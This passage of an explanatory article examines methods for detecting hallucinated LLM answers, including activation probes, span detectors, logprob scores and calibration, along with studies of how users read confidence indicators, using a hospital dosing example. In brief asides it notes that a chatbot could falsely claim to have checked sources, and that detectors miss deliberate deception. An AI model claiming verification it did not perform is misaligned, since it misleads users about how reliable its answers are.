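The software joins the documents, question and answer into one text, which the observer processes in a single forward pass without generating any text. The software then averages the activations of the answer tokens at a middle layer. It leaves out the document tokens because they are the same whether or not the answer is faithful. It then rescales the average, compresses it to 512 numbers, and applies a weighted sum like the one above to get a probability that some part of the answer is unsupported.

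Several of these choices matter more than one might expect. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, and reading a single token instead of the average lowered it by at least 0.07. Without the compression, the probe on the largest observer memorised its training data, with an AUROC of 0.9995 in training and 0.80 on new answers. (Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, fixed this just as well.)

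The researchers trained and tested the probe on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers in which people marked every unsupported passage. The test covers 2,700 answers from six models, divided equally between question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text. About 35% of the answers contain something unsupported. The researchers compared the probe with LettuceDetect, a small classifier, also trained on RAGTruth, that marks unsupported spans of text. They also averaged the two scores. The times are means per answer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

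| Checker | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base | 0.840 | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe, 3B observer | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe, 7B observer | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Grounding Probe, 8B observer | 0.888 | 120 ms |
| Grounding Probe, 14B observer | 0.894 | 198 ms |
| 3B observer with LettuceDetect, large | 0.915 | at least 81 ms |
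| 14B observer with LettuceDetect, large | 0.924 | at least 198 ms |

The smallest observer ranks answers better than the large span detector and takes less time. Increasing the observer's size from 3 to 14 billion parameters more than triples the time taken and improves the ranking by 0.015. Adding the span detector to the small observer improves it by more than twice as much, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The probe outperforms the detector most on summaries (0.84 against 0.75), while the detector does slightly better on text generated from structured data. Averaging both scores for every answer also led to better decisions than using the probe only when the detector was unsure.

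The times for the pairings are lower bounds because they assume both components can run at once without slowing each other down. The researchers timed each component separately and took the longer of the two times for each answer. When they ran both at once on two A100s in one machine, the pair took 1.33 times as long as this method predicts. At that ratio, the larger pairing would take about 263 ms instead of 198 ms. Running its components one after the other would take 279 ms.

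All of these checks start only when the answer is complete, so they add a delay after the last word. Obeso and colleagues' probe works as the text appears. A quarter-second delay is still short compared with the three seconds or more that a parallel multi-sample check takes in the earlier example.

The observer also has a length limit that could matter in a hospital. The software shortens any input over 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end, where the answer is. A 1,000-token dosing sheet fits easily, but a long treatment protocol could cause some or all of the answer to be cut off. None of the test inputs came close to the limit.

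### Which comparisons are fair

Every checker in the table scored the same 2,700 answers, so their results can be compared directly. Adding the probe to the large span detector improved its score by 0.060 (95% interval 0.050 to 0.070), which is well beyond chance. MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a document supports a statement, scored only 0.663. But the researchers used it as released, while the probe and LettuceDetect had been trained on RAGTruth's annotations, so MiniCheck may have scored lower partly because it hadn't learned the annotators' conventions.

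The pooled figures also overstate how well every detector works, because they mix answers from six models whose error rates run from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B. When a wrong answer from Mistral is paired with a right one from GPT-4, a detector can rank them correctly just by recognising the weaker model's style. When each model's answers are scored separately, the 14B probe averages 0.857, compared with 0.894 on the pooled answers. On GPT-4's answers alone it scores 0.811, or 0.872 when combined with the span detector. These lower figures are a better guide for an operator, who has only one assistant.

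The table's figures aren't directly comparable with published results from other protocols. LUMINA, the best earlier method based on internal activations, has a reported score of 0.857 for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, evaluated separately. On the same two models, the larger pairing averages 0.865 and the probe alone averages 0.818, but Rathmayr and colleagues don't claim an improvement over LUMINA. Their contribution is a detector that doesn't need the generator's weights.

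Comparisons with Obeso and colleagues' 0.90, or with semantic entropy's 0.79 in the *Nature* experiments, are even less informative. Those scores measure how well a method detects whether a statement is factually true, and Obeso and colleagues scored single entities, not whole answers. A Grounding Probe checks only whether an answer is faithful to the documents, so it should flag even a correct dose that the model recalled from training if the sheet doesn't contain it.

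How well one probe works on a new generator is less certain than its design suggests. When the researchers retrained it without one of the six models, its score fell by at most about 0.02, but all six models date from 2023. On a second dataset, HaluEval, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The tests included no medical, legal or financial datasets and were only in English.

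### What users of closed models can do

Token-probability scores would be the natural choice for a rented model because they are nearly free, but fewer providers now return the log probabilities ("logprobs") needed to compute them.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its Responses interface, still lists an option to include logprobs with the model's messages, but the option does not guarantee that a given model returns any. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports getting logprobs from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but an empty list once the reply had to follow a fixed format. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents lost them on switching from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. According to a reply in that thread, OpenAI's reasoning models have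 lacked logprobs since o1-preview.

Google stopped returning logprobs for its newer Gemini models within about a year of introducing them. Dong (2025) announced logprobs on Vertex AI in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users of Gemini 3 and 3.1 later found that requests that had worked the day before returned an error, according to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In another thread on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the system was working as intended and that logprobs are "no longer returned for 3.X models". Google's newer Interactions interface also omits the settings for them, as a developer noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. The reports of the removal are forum posts, not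 formal documentation, and they don't cover Gemini 4.

Anthropic provides a compatibility layer that lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's software to Claude. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprobs settings as "Ignored", and most ignored settings produce no error, so a careless developer might not notice that the score isn't based on any data. The layer also returns only one answer per request and doesn't support prompt caching, so a check that samples several answers would resend the whole prompt each time. In the earlier example, that would cost 11 times as much as a single reply. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing and supports caching in its own interface.

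An operator who depends on token probabilities should test the exact model and settings it plans to use, and have another method ready in case the provider withdraws them. Turning off the model's reasoning to regain access to them may not be worthwhile, since the model could then make more errors to detect.

Verbalised confidence and discrete semantic entropy work without token probabilities. If the answer should rest on supplied documents, a separate checker such as LettuceDetect or a Grounding Probe is faster than resampling. Ten extra samples per short answer would add at least $1,500 to the hospital group's daily bill. The 14B probe would need 33 minutes of A100 time to check the day's 10,000 answers, and the 3B probe would need ten. The hospital group would still have to keep a processor running all day, because nurses send questions throughout the day.

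An observer model can also help check answers to questions without a source document, though these are harder to check this way. Obeso and colleagues tested this on world knowledge by passing finished answers from each of five open models through the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they probed the model that wrote the answer. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small observer lacks the knowledge to recognise a correct but obscure fact. The largest model in the test had 70 billion parameters, so AUROC could fall further when a small open model checks answers from GPT-6 Astra.

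## Why a detection score is not yet a probability of error

A nurse who sees "85% likely to be wrong" beside a dose will probably take the number literally, but it may not be accurate even if the detector has an excellent AUROC. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks wrong answers above correct ones. Suppose it scores four dose answers 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and only the first is wrong. The ranking is perfect, but the scores add up to 3.5, so if they were probabilities, we would expect three or four errors instead of one.

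### What a warning means when errors are rare

A detector that shows only a warning, with no percentage, can mislead in a similar way. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector in the earlier example flagged 135, of which 40 were wrong, so a flagged answer has about a 30% chance of being wrong. Users who know that the detector catches 80% of wrong answers may mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged answer is wrong. The warning is still worth acting on, because 30% is six times the overall error rate of 5%, but about seven in ten warnings concern a correct dose.

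Of the other 865 answers, which carry no warning, ten are wrong. A nurse who sees no warning therefore has about a one in 87 chance of reading a wrong answer, down from one in 20. That is reassuring for a single question, but a hospital group with 10,000 questions a day would still show its nurses about 100 wrong doses daily without a warning.

Both figures depend on how often the model is wrong:

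P(wrong | flagged) = r × c ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of all answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and f is the share of right answers that it flags. In the table, c stays at 80% and f at 10%, and only r changes.

| Answers that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
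| 1% | 107 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 240 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 35% | 345 | 81% | 10.7% |

Test sets often contain far more errors than a good product would produce. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 93% of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but on only 2.5% of multiple-choice commonsense questions. When errors are rarer in the product than in the test set, a detector whose warnings were usually correct in testing can produce mostly false alarms.

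*HALLMARK* (2026) shows how severe this problem can be in tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. This implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one. When 1% to 2% of references are fabricated, even the best tool in the comparison raises four or five false alarms for each fabrication it finds.

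When errors are rare, a low false-alarm rate can matter more than catching every error. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations. A specially trained detector found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, so 93% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, found 17 and wrongly flagged three or four of the other reviews (0.3%). An editor who must find every case would still prefer the first detector, since reading 272 reviews is much less work than reading 1,161.

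### Measuring and repairing calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system's stated confidence is from the actual frequency of right answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose the hospital's screen shows 30% confidence for the 135 flagged answers and 90% for the other 865. In fact 70% of the flagged answers and 99% of the others are right. The ECE is 0.135 × 0.40 + 0.865 × 0.09, or about 0.13, so the displayed confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average.

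*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that a low ECE can hide a failure that an operator could easily predict. If the screen shows 90% for all 1,000 answers and 900 are right, the ECE is zero. It is still zero if 100 of those answers concern kidney patients and only 60 of the 100 are right. A hospital should therefore also measure calibration for each group it worries about.

An operator can recalibrate a detector using a sample of answers from the operator's own system that people have graded. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, p = σ(a × s + b), that converts a raw score s into a probability p. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number to make all the confidence levels more or less extreme.

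Platt scaling can work well with little data. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for models whose internals are hidden, Platt scaling with 100 graded answers per model cut the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression on confidence expressed in words. One very small model's expressed confidence was near total, but its answers were little better than chance, giving an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered this only to 0.262, because it can't lower confidence below one half, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Isotonic regression also calibrated well, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, and sometimes into one, which leaves an operator few thresholds to choose from.

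A hundred graded answers may be too few when errors are rare. At a 5% error rate, they would contain about five errors, and 300 unflagged answers from the example detector would contain only three or four. The hospital would probably need to grade many hundreds of answers to learn how often an unflagged dose is wrong.

Recalibration changes the scores but adds no information about which answers are wrong. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), Platt scaling compressed one model's confidence scores into the range from 0.56 to 0.61. The expected calibration error was an excellent 0.021, but the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing.

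The Grounding Probe, which checks answers against documents using a separate model's activations, performed worse when fewer answers contained errors. Rathmayr and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.073 to 0.088 on their pooled test, where 34.9% of answers contained something unsupported. They also report F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. At the default threshold of 0.5, the largest probe had an F1 of 0.763, close to the best any threshold could achieve. Its F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which had error rates near 10%.

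Part of that fall follows from the lower error rate alone. The example detector's F1 drops from 0.81 to 0.59 when the error rate goes from 35% to 10%, even though it catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of correct answers. The probe's F1 falls more steeply, probably because the probe is also worse at ranking these two models' answers and because 0.5 is no longer a good threshold. Calibration also varied by task, with an ECE of up to 0.121. Averaging the probe's score with a span detector's reduced the pooled ECE to 0.037, but F1 on the two low-error models was still only 0.56 to 0.58. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that an operator whose error rate differs from the test's must set its own threshold.

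If only the error rate has changed, an operator can correct the probabilities without refitting by multiplying the odds that an answer is wrong by the ratio of the new overall odds of error to the old. For example, a flagged answer that is 81% likely to be wrong at a 35% error rate has odds of 4.3. If the error rate falls to 5%, the ratio is 0.098, so the odds become 0.42, or a 30% chance of error, as in the table. The correction fails if the detector also separates right answers from wrong ones better or worse on the new questions.

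### Errors the model repeats with confidence

Recalibration cannot expose a false answer that gets the same score as a true one, as can happen when a model gives the same obsolete dose every time. Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy also misses deliberate deception and faulty reasoning learned in training.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this weakens each kind of detector. It tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors, where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, and on errors where the meaning varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four open models and two sets of questions.

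| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing here because these errors, by definition, don't vary between samples, while some right answers do. It therefore rates the errors as safer than many right answers. The probes' performance drops less, so the activations seem to carry some information that the model's answers don't. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar gap on questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored 0.77 to 0.92.

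Estimates of how common such errors are depend on the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) counted a wrong answer as repeated if at least two of three samples agreed on it, and found that repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. The 12% figure is a better guide to what a ten-sample check will miss completely. The looser test also counts errors that more samples might reveal.

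Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trace much of the problem to the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. They put about 22,000 factual questions to five open models before and after this training, and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. These made up at most 0.5% of the raw models' answers but 2.5% to 9.3% of the chat versions' answers. Their counts imply that 11% to 26% of the chat versions' answers with probabilities this high were wrong. One model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Of the wrong answers with probabilities of at least 0.95, 68.4% came back unchanged when the researchers sampled ten more answers.

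Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on the raw models to 0.51 on the chat versions. Most operators would probably see a smaller fall. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of published detectors, measured an average of 0.76 on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Huang's team also tested. Huang's team sampled at a lower temperature, which makes answers more alike and may explain some of the difference.

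Larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between responses to the same question became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave a self-consistent wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' combined probe uses this difference with a single pass through the second model, which takes much less compute than sampling from both.

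Letting models express doubt also helps. Kim and colleagues studied errors that models repeated without expressing doubt, however the question was worded. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced these errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, mostly because the models now expressed doubt. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 34.2% before the instruction, though the detectors differed widely.

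### Why published accuracy may not carry over

To test a detector, researchers usually use software to decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a short reference answer, and count a low match as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* repeated such tests using a language model to judge the answers instead. On Google searches answered by Mistral 7B, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 and semantic entropy's from 0.836 to 0.729. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC for both methods barely changed, so poor labels don't inflate every result.

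In the same study, people agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on typical answers. ROUGE also tends to give long answers low scores, which makes a detector that only measures length look accurate. Simple measures of length matched or beat several established detectors. Rathmayr and colleagues checked their probe for this flaw by comparing only answers of similar length, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

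A language model can also be a poor judge if its instructions are vague. Suppose the reference gives "20 mg" and the answer correctly adds that the patient should take it with food. A judge told to look for support in the reference will mark that answer as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers and found that GPT-5.4, given such instructions, marked 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinations.

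Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.02 and 0.31 with those instructions. When they told it to penalise only contradictions and false claims, it scored 0.62 to 0.78, close to the 0.81 between two human annotators. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with either version, so an operator can't assume that two capable judges will apply the same instructions in the same way. The short-answer experiments in *Nature* also labelled answers by comparing them with a reference, so their AUROC of 0.79 is less certain than it appears.

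Researchers don't always mean the same thing by hallucination either. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, and 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. So two detectors with the same AUROC may have been detecting different things.

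Many methods look better when tested on short questions. In tests by Kang and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.799 on trivia but 0.682 on biographies, and a probe's score fell from 0.850 to 0.651. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested the detection of single wrong details on 17 models and found that scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many correct details.

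Trained detectors can also lose accuracy when applied to a model they were not trained on. *CHORD* (2026) describes a small test in which three kinds of detector, each trained on one open model, dropped to near-random accuracy on two others of similar size. New subject matter lowers accuracy less consistently. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither its new probe nor a standard one transferred reliably between question sets. *TriLens* (2026) did better, with an average AUROC of 0.848 on datasets it was not trained on, compared with 0.907 on those it was. Two older probes averaged 0.738 and 0.678 on unfamiliar datasets.

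Even a change of wording can make a detector perform worse. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on medical questions in textbook language lost an average of 0.095 AUROC on three other styles, with the largest loss on questions written like notes. A hospital should therefore test a detector on questions as its nurses type them. If the detector's ranking of answers has deteriorated, recalibration won't restore it. *Pinocchio* recovered good calibration on unfamiliar subjects, but not the AUROC it had lost.

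## Forms of certainty indicator and what people take them to mean

Even with a well-calibrated score, the hospital has to decide what the nurse sees beside the 40 mg dose. The same low score can be shown in several forms, each of which omits some information.

| Form | What the nurse might see | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "30% confident" | The degree of doubt, on a fine scale | What the number is a percentage of |
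| High/low label | "Low confidence" | Which side of a cut-off the score falls on | Where the cut-off is, and how close the score is to it |
| Hedged wording | "The dose may be 40 mg" | Doubt, in ordinary language | How much doubt, and whether any detector measured it |
| Highlighting | "40 mg" in red | Which words are doubtful | Why they are doubtful, and any errors the detector missed |
| Score with reasons | "Low confidence: this may be the dose for healthy kidneys" | What to check | Whether that reason is what lowered the score |
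| Score beside sources | "Low confidence", with a link to the dosing sheet | Where to check | Whether the source supports the answer, and whether it is right |

### Competing readings of "85% confident"

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a phone chat about a drug's side effects. One reply had a high confidence mark, such as 85%, and another had a low one, such as 30%.

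All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between these interpretations during the interview.

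A nurse would act differently on each of these readings. Suppose the assistant makes 20 statements about a drug and the screen shows 85%. If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is a 15% chance that it contains an error. If it is the share of statements that are correct, three of the 20 are wrong, and one of those could be about the dose. A nurse who thinks the system has already verified the answer has no reason to open the dosing sheet.

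A consistency score measures only how closely answers agree, so it fits none of these readings. The ten dose answers had a rescaled semantic entropy of 0.65, and showing that to a nurse as "65% confident" would encourage her to read it as a probability. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents and how the system calculates it. A hospital with enough graded answers could also write "about 85 of 100 answers with this score were right", though the researchers didn't test that wording.

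### Numbers, labels and hedges

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but some found percentages vague without an explanation of the calculation. A label was often enough for a simple question. For a question about a drug, one interviewee wanted a score of 100%, which a calibrated detector would almost never show.

Hedged wording is the easiest form to fit into a chat, and probably the least precise. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies of the numbers people attach to such phrases. On average, "very likely" means about 85%, "quite likely" 72%, "somewhat likely" 59% and "very unlikely" 12%. Individual readers' interpretations vary widely around such averages. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree well enough on five expressions ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely")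 for doctors and intelligence agencies to build standard scales from them. An operator could have software use a calibrated score to choose one of the five.

A model can also write hedges unprompted, without a detector. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task. A hedge can also contain a factual claim. One of the low-confidence answers that Warren and colleagues wrote for their experiment included the words "not all the sources I checked agree". If a chatbot wrote that without having checked any sources, the warning would be a hallucination and would encourage readers to believe that the system had done some verification.

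### How much an indicator changes first impressions

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. 79% rated it important to know when the chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning and 59% for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. They may want a warning to appear without having to ask for it, or they may doubt a chatbot's assessment of its own answers. The survey measures demand for an indicator and can't show whether people would use one well.

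The experiment took place a month later with 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Participants saw one of these beneath the answer: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons combined with confident or hedged wording, or nothing.

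Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The same participants rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The displayed confidence therefore had about the same effect on ratings as the answer's actual correctness, and both effects were small.

The researchers varied the displayed confidence independently of correctness, so wrong answers could carry a high-confidence mark and right ones a low-confidence mark. This design isolates how much a mark alone can influence readers. It can't show whether a detector that is usually right would help, because the marks contained no information about whether the answers were correct. The study also measured impressions rather than decisions such as choosing a dose or looking one up, and people might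 pay more attention to a warning when they have to act on the answer.

Differences between the forms were small too. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest for the plain confidence label, followed by source icons, with both about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations above percentages. The comparison somewhat favours the source icons, because some people in the percentage group saw a low-confidence mark, while the icons alone carried no warning.

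These differences vanished once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. This is only weak evidence against indicators, because readers who already know whether an answer is correct don't need one. But it does suggest that a well-designed label won't protect a chatbot's reputation when its answers are bad.

Overconfident marks may damage trust. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence mark and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The first group's higher starting rating may explain part of that gap. Interviewees had also said that a confident error would be much worse than a correct answer marked as doubtful, and one said a confident error would probably make them stop using AI. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that indicators should err towards low confidence. In a hospital, nurses would then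 check the dosing sheet more often for doses that were right, and they might learn to ignore the warning.

People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others. The researchers think confidence marks also had less influence on medical answers, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level when they analyzed perceived accuracy.

### Highlighting and the rise in trust

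Highlighting shows which part of an answer is doubtful. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of highlighting in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Its "factuality score" is a grounding score for each piece of text.

Participants saw a question, a source they were told to treat as accurate, and an answer containing errors. They rated the plain answer first, then six marked-up versions in three designs. One design coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, another coloured only text that scored below a threshold, and the third added the numerical scores with coloured underlines. Each design had a phrase version and a term version, and the term version mostly marked single words. The question was about Beyoncé's films in the first experiment, and about either medicine or human resources in the second. The table gives mean ratings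 on a seven-point scale.

| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Phrases, low scores only | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases, with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Terms, all coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
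| Terms, low scores only | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms, with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Participants in both experiments preferred the design that coloured every phrase. Do and colleagues also describe it as making answers easier to check, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the first experiment. In the second, where the answers had more marked terms, participants found checking clearly harder with numbers on individual terms than with no marking.

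Users in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) were also divided over a word-by-word heatmap, which some called an "attention guide" and others "visual noise". The heatmap coloured words by token probability, so some dark red words may reflect a choice of phrasing rather than a doubtful fact. The study also tested a single bar for the whole answer and a diagram of the reasoning steps. One participant in the study wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined."

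Do and colleagues recommend showing these scores to increase trust, which rose significantly in 11 of the 12 comparisons with the plain answer. But about half of the Beyoncé answer was wrong, so it isn't obvious that people should trust the system more. The researchers argue that trust moved in the right direction for each person. Most participants had already noticed errors in the plain answer, and their trust rose when they saw those errors marked. Trust fell among the few who had thought the answer accurate (17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second).

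That explanation is reasonable, and even the higher ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale. However, some of this pattern could appear even if the design had no effect, because people were grouped by their first impression, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. The markings were also unusually reliable. The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment. In the second, they computed them by comparing the edited answer with its correct original, which no deployed detector would have. With a detector like Obeso and colleagues' probe, more than half of the flags could be false alarms, and people might still find the colours reassuring.

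Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite effect on trust in a larger experiment, which showed AI search results to 4,927 US adults. Highlighting uncertain text in orange made people less trusting of the results and less willing to share them. Trust fell less when the system also marked high-certainty text in green. One likely reason for the difference is that Do and colleagues' participants had the source in front of them and could see that the colours were right. Li and Aral's participants may only have learned from the orange text that the system was unsure.

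An indicator succeeds if it raises people's trust in right answers and lowers their trust in wrong ones, so a rise or fall in trust alone is a poor measure of success. Do and colleagues couldn't test whether an indicator did both, because every answer they used contained errors.

Colour can also make a wrong answer look well supported. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights facts in an answer and the matching facts in the question, and warns that the highlights may fool users into accepting errors. It suggests making highlights fainter where a second model has low confidence in them. In a trial, the second model gave low confidence to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers, compared with 6.0% in correct ones. But it gave high confidence to 73% of highlights in wrong answers, so most would have stayed at full strength.

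### Reasons and sources a reader can check

Highlighting shows which words are doubtful but not what might be wrong with them. One participant in the *U-Lens* study (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complained, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The study's system ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains what could be wrong with each (for example, a place name may be confused with another) and suggests how to check it.

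Eighteen people tried both U-Lens and a plain label of low, medium or high on each sentence. They could make up to five checks per text. With the labels, they used an average of 1.75 checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens, but U-Lens didn't make their verdicts significantly more accurate. Eight thought the explanations were repetitive or contained too much information, and some worried that they had stopped reading the unmarked text. Users also can't see that an explanation may be a useful guess about the error but not the cause of the low score. The scores for individual words and sentences come from signals recorded while the model writes, and these signals don't include a reason, so the software has to supply one.

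Cited sources let readers judge the evidence for themselves, but only if readers open them. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. A "high confidence" label beside a broken or invented link could make a false answer look even better supported.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested an indicator that readers can check with one click. Their writing assistant quotes from a library of 162 documents on climate storytelling, and software compares each quote with the original text. An exact match scores 1. Paraphrases and omissions lower the score, and a quote that shares only scattered keywords with the source scores below 0.4. The interface underlines quotes in green for scores of 0.8 or more, yellow for 0.4 to 0.8, and red for anything lower.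 Clicking on a quote opens the document at the passage it came from.

The yellow and red underlines were seldom wrong. Of 1,340 quotes, 84 were underlined in yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of those (94%) were incorrect, including 37 that the model had made up. In the dose example, only about 30% of the warnings were correct. The researchers reviewed only the flagged quotes, so they don't know how many incorrect quotes were underlined in green.

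Twenty-six creative professionals used the assistant with and without the coloured, clickable quotes. With them, average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, but nearly 95% of the 21.4 were on the new underlines. Hovers on the ordinary citation badges, which both versions had, fell to about 1.2 per person. People opened source documents slightly more often (2.6 times instead of 1.8), but the difference could easily be chance. They didn't find checking any easier. They hovered more over each low-confidence quote than over each high-confidence one, so the colours seem to have directed their attention to the right places.

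This indicator avoids much of the confusion over "85% confident" because a reader can see what the software compared. But like any grounding check, it can't show whether the source is right. One participant called some of the assistant's answers about hydrogen misleading and factually incorrect, and another noticed outdated sources.

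## Whether certainty indicators improve people's decisions

A hospital that shows nurses a certainty indicator wants them to give fewer wrong doses. The argument that it will work has four premises:

1. The score tracks correctness, so wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones.
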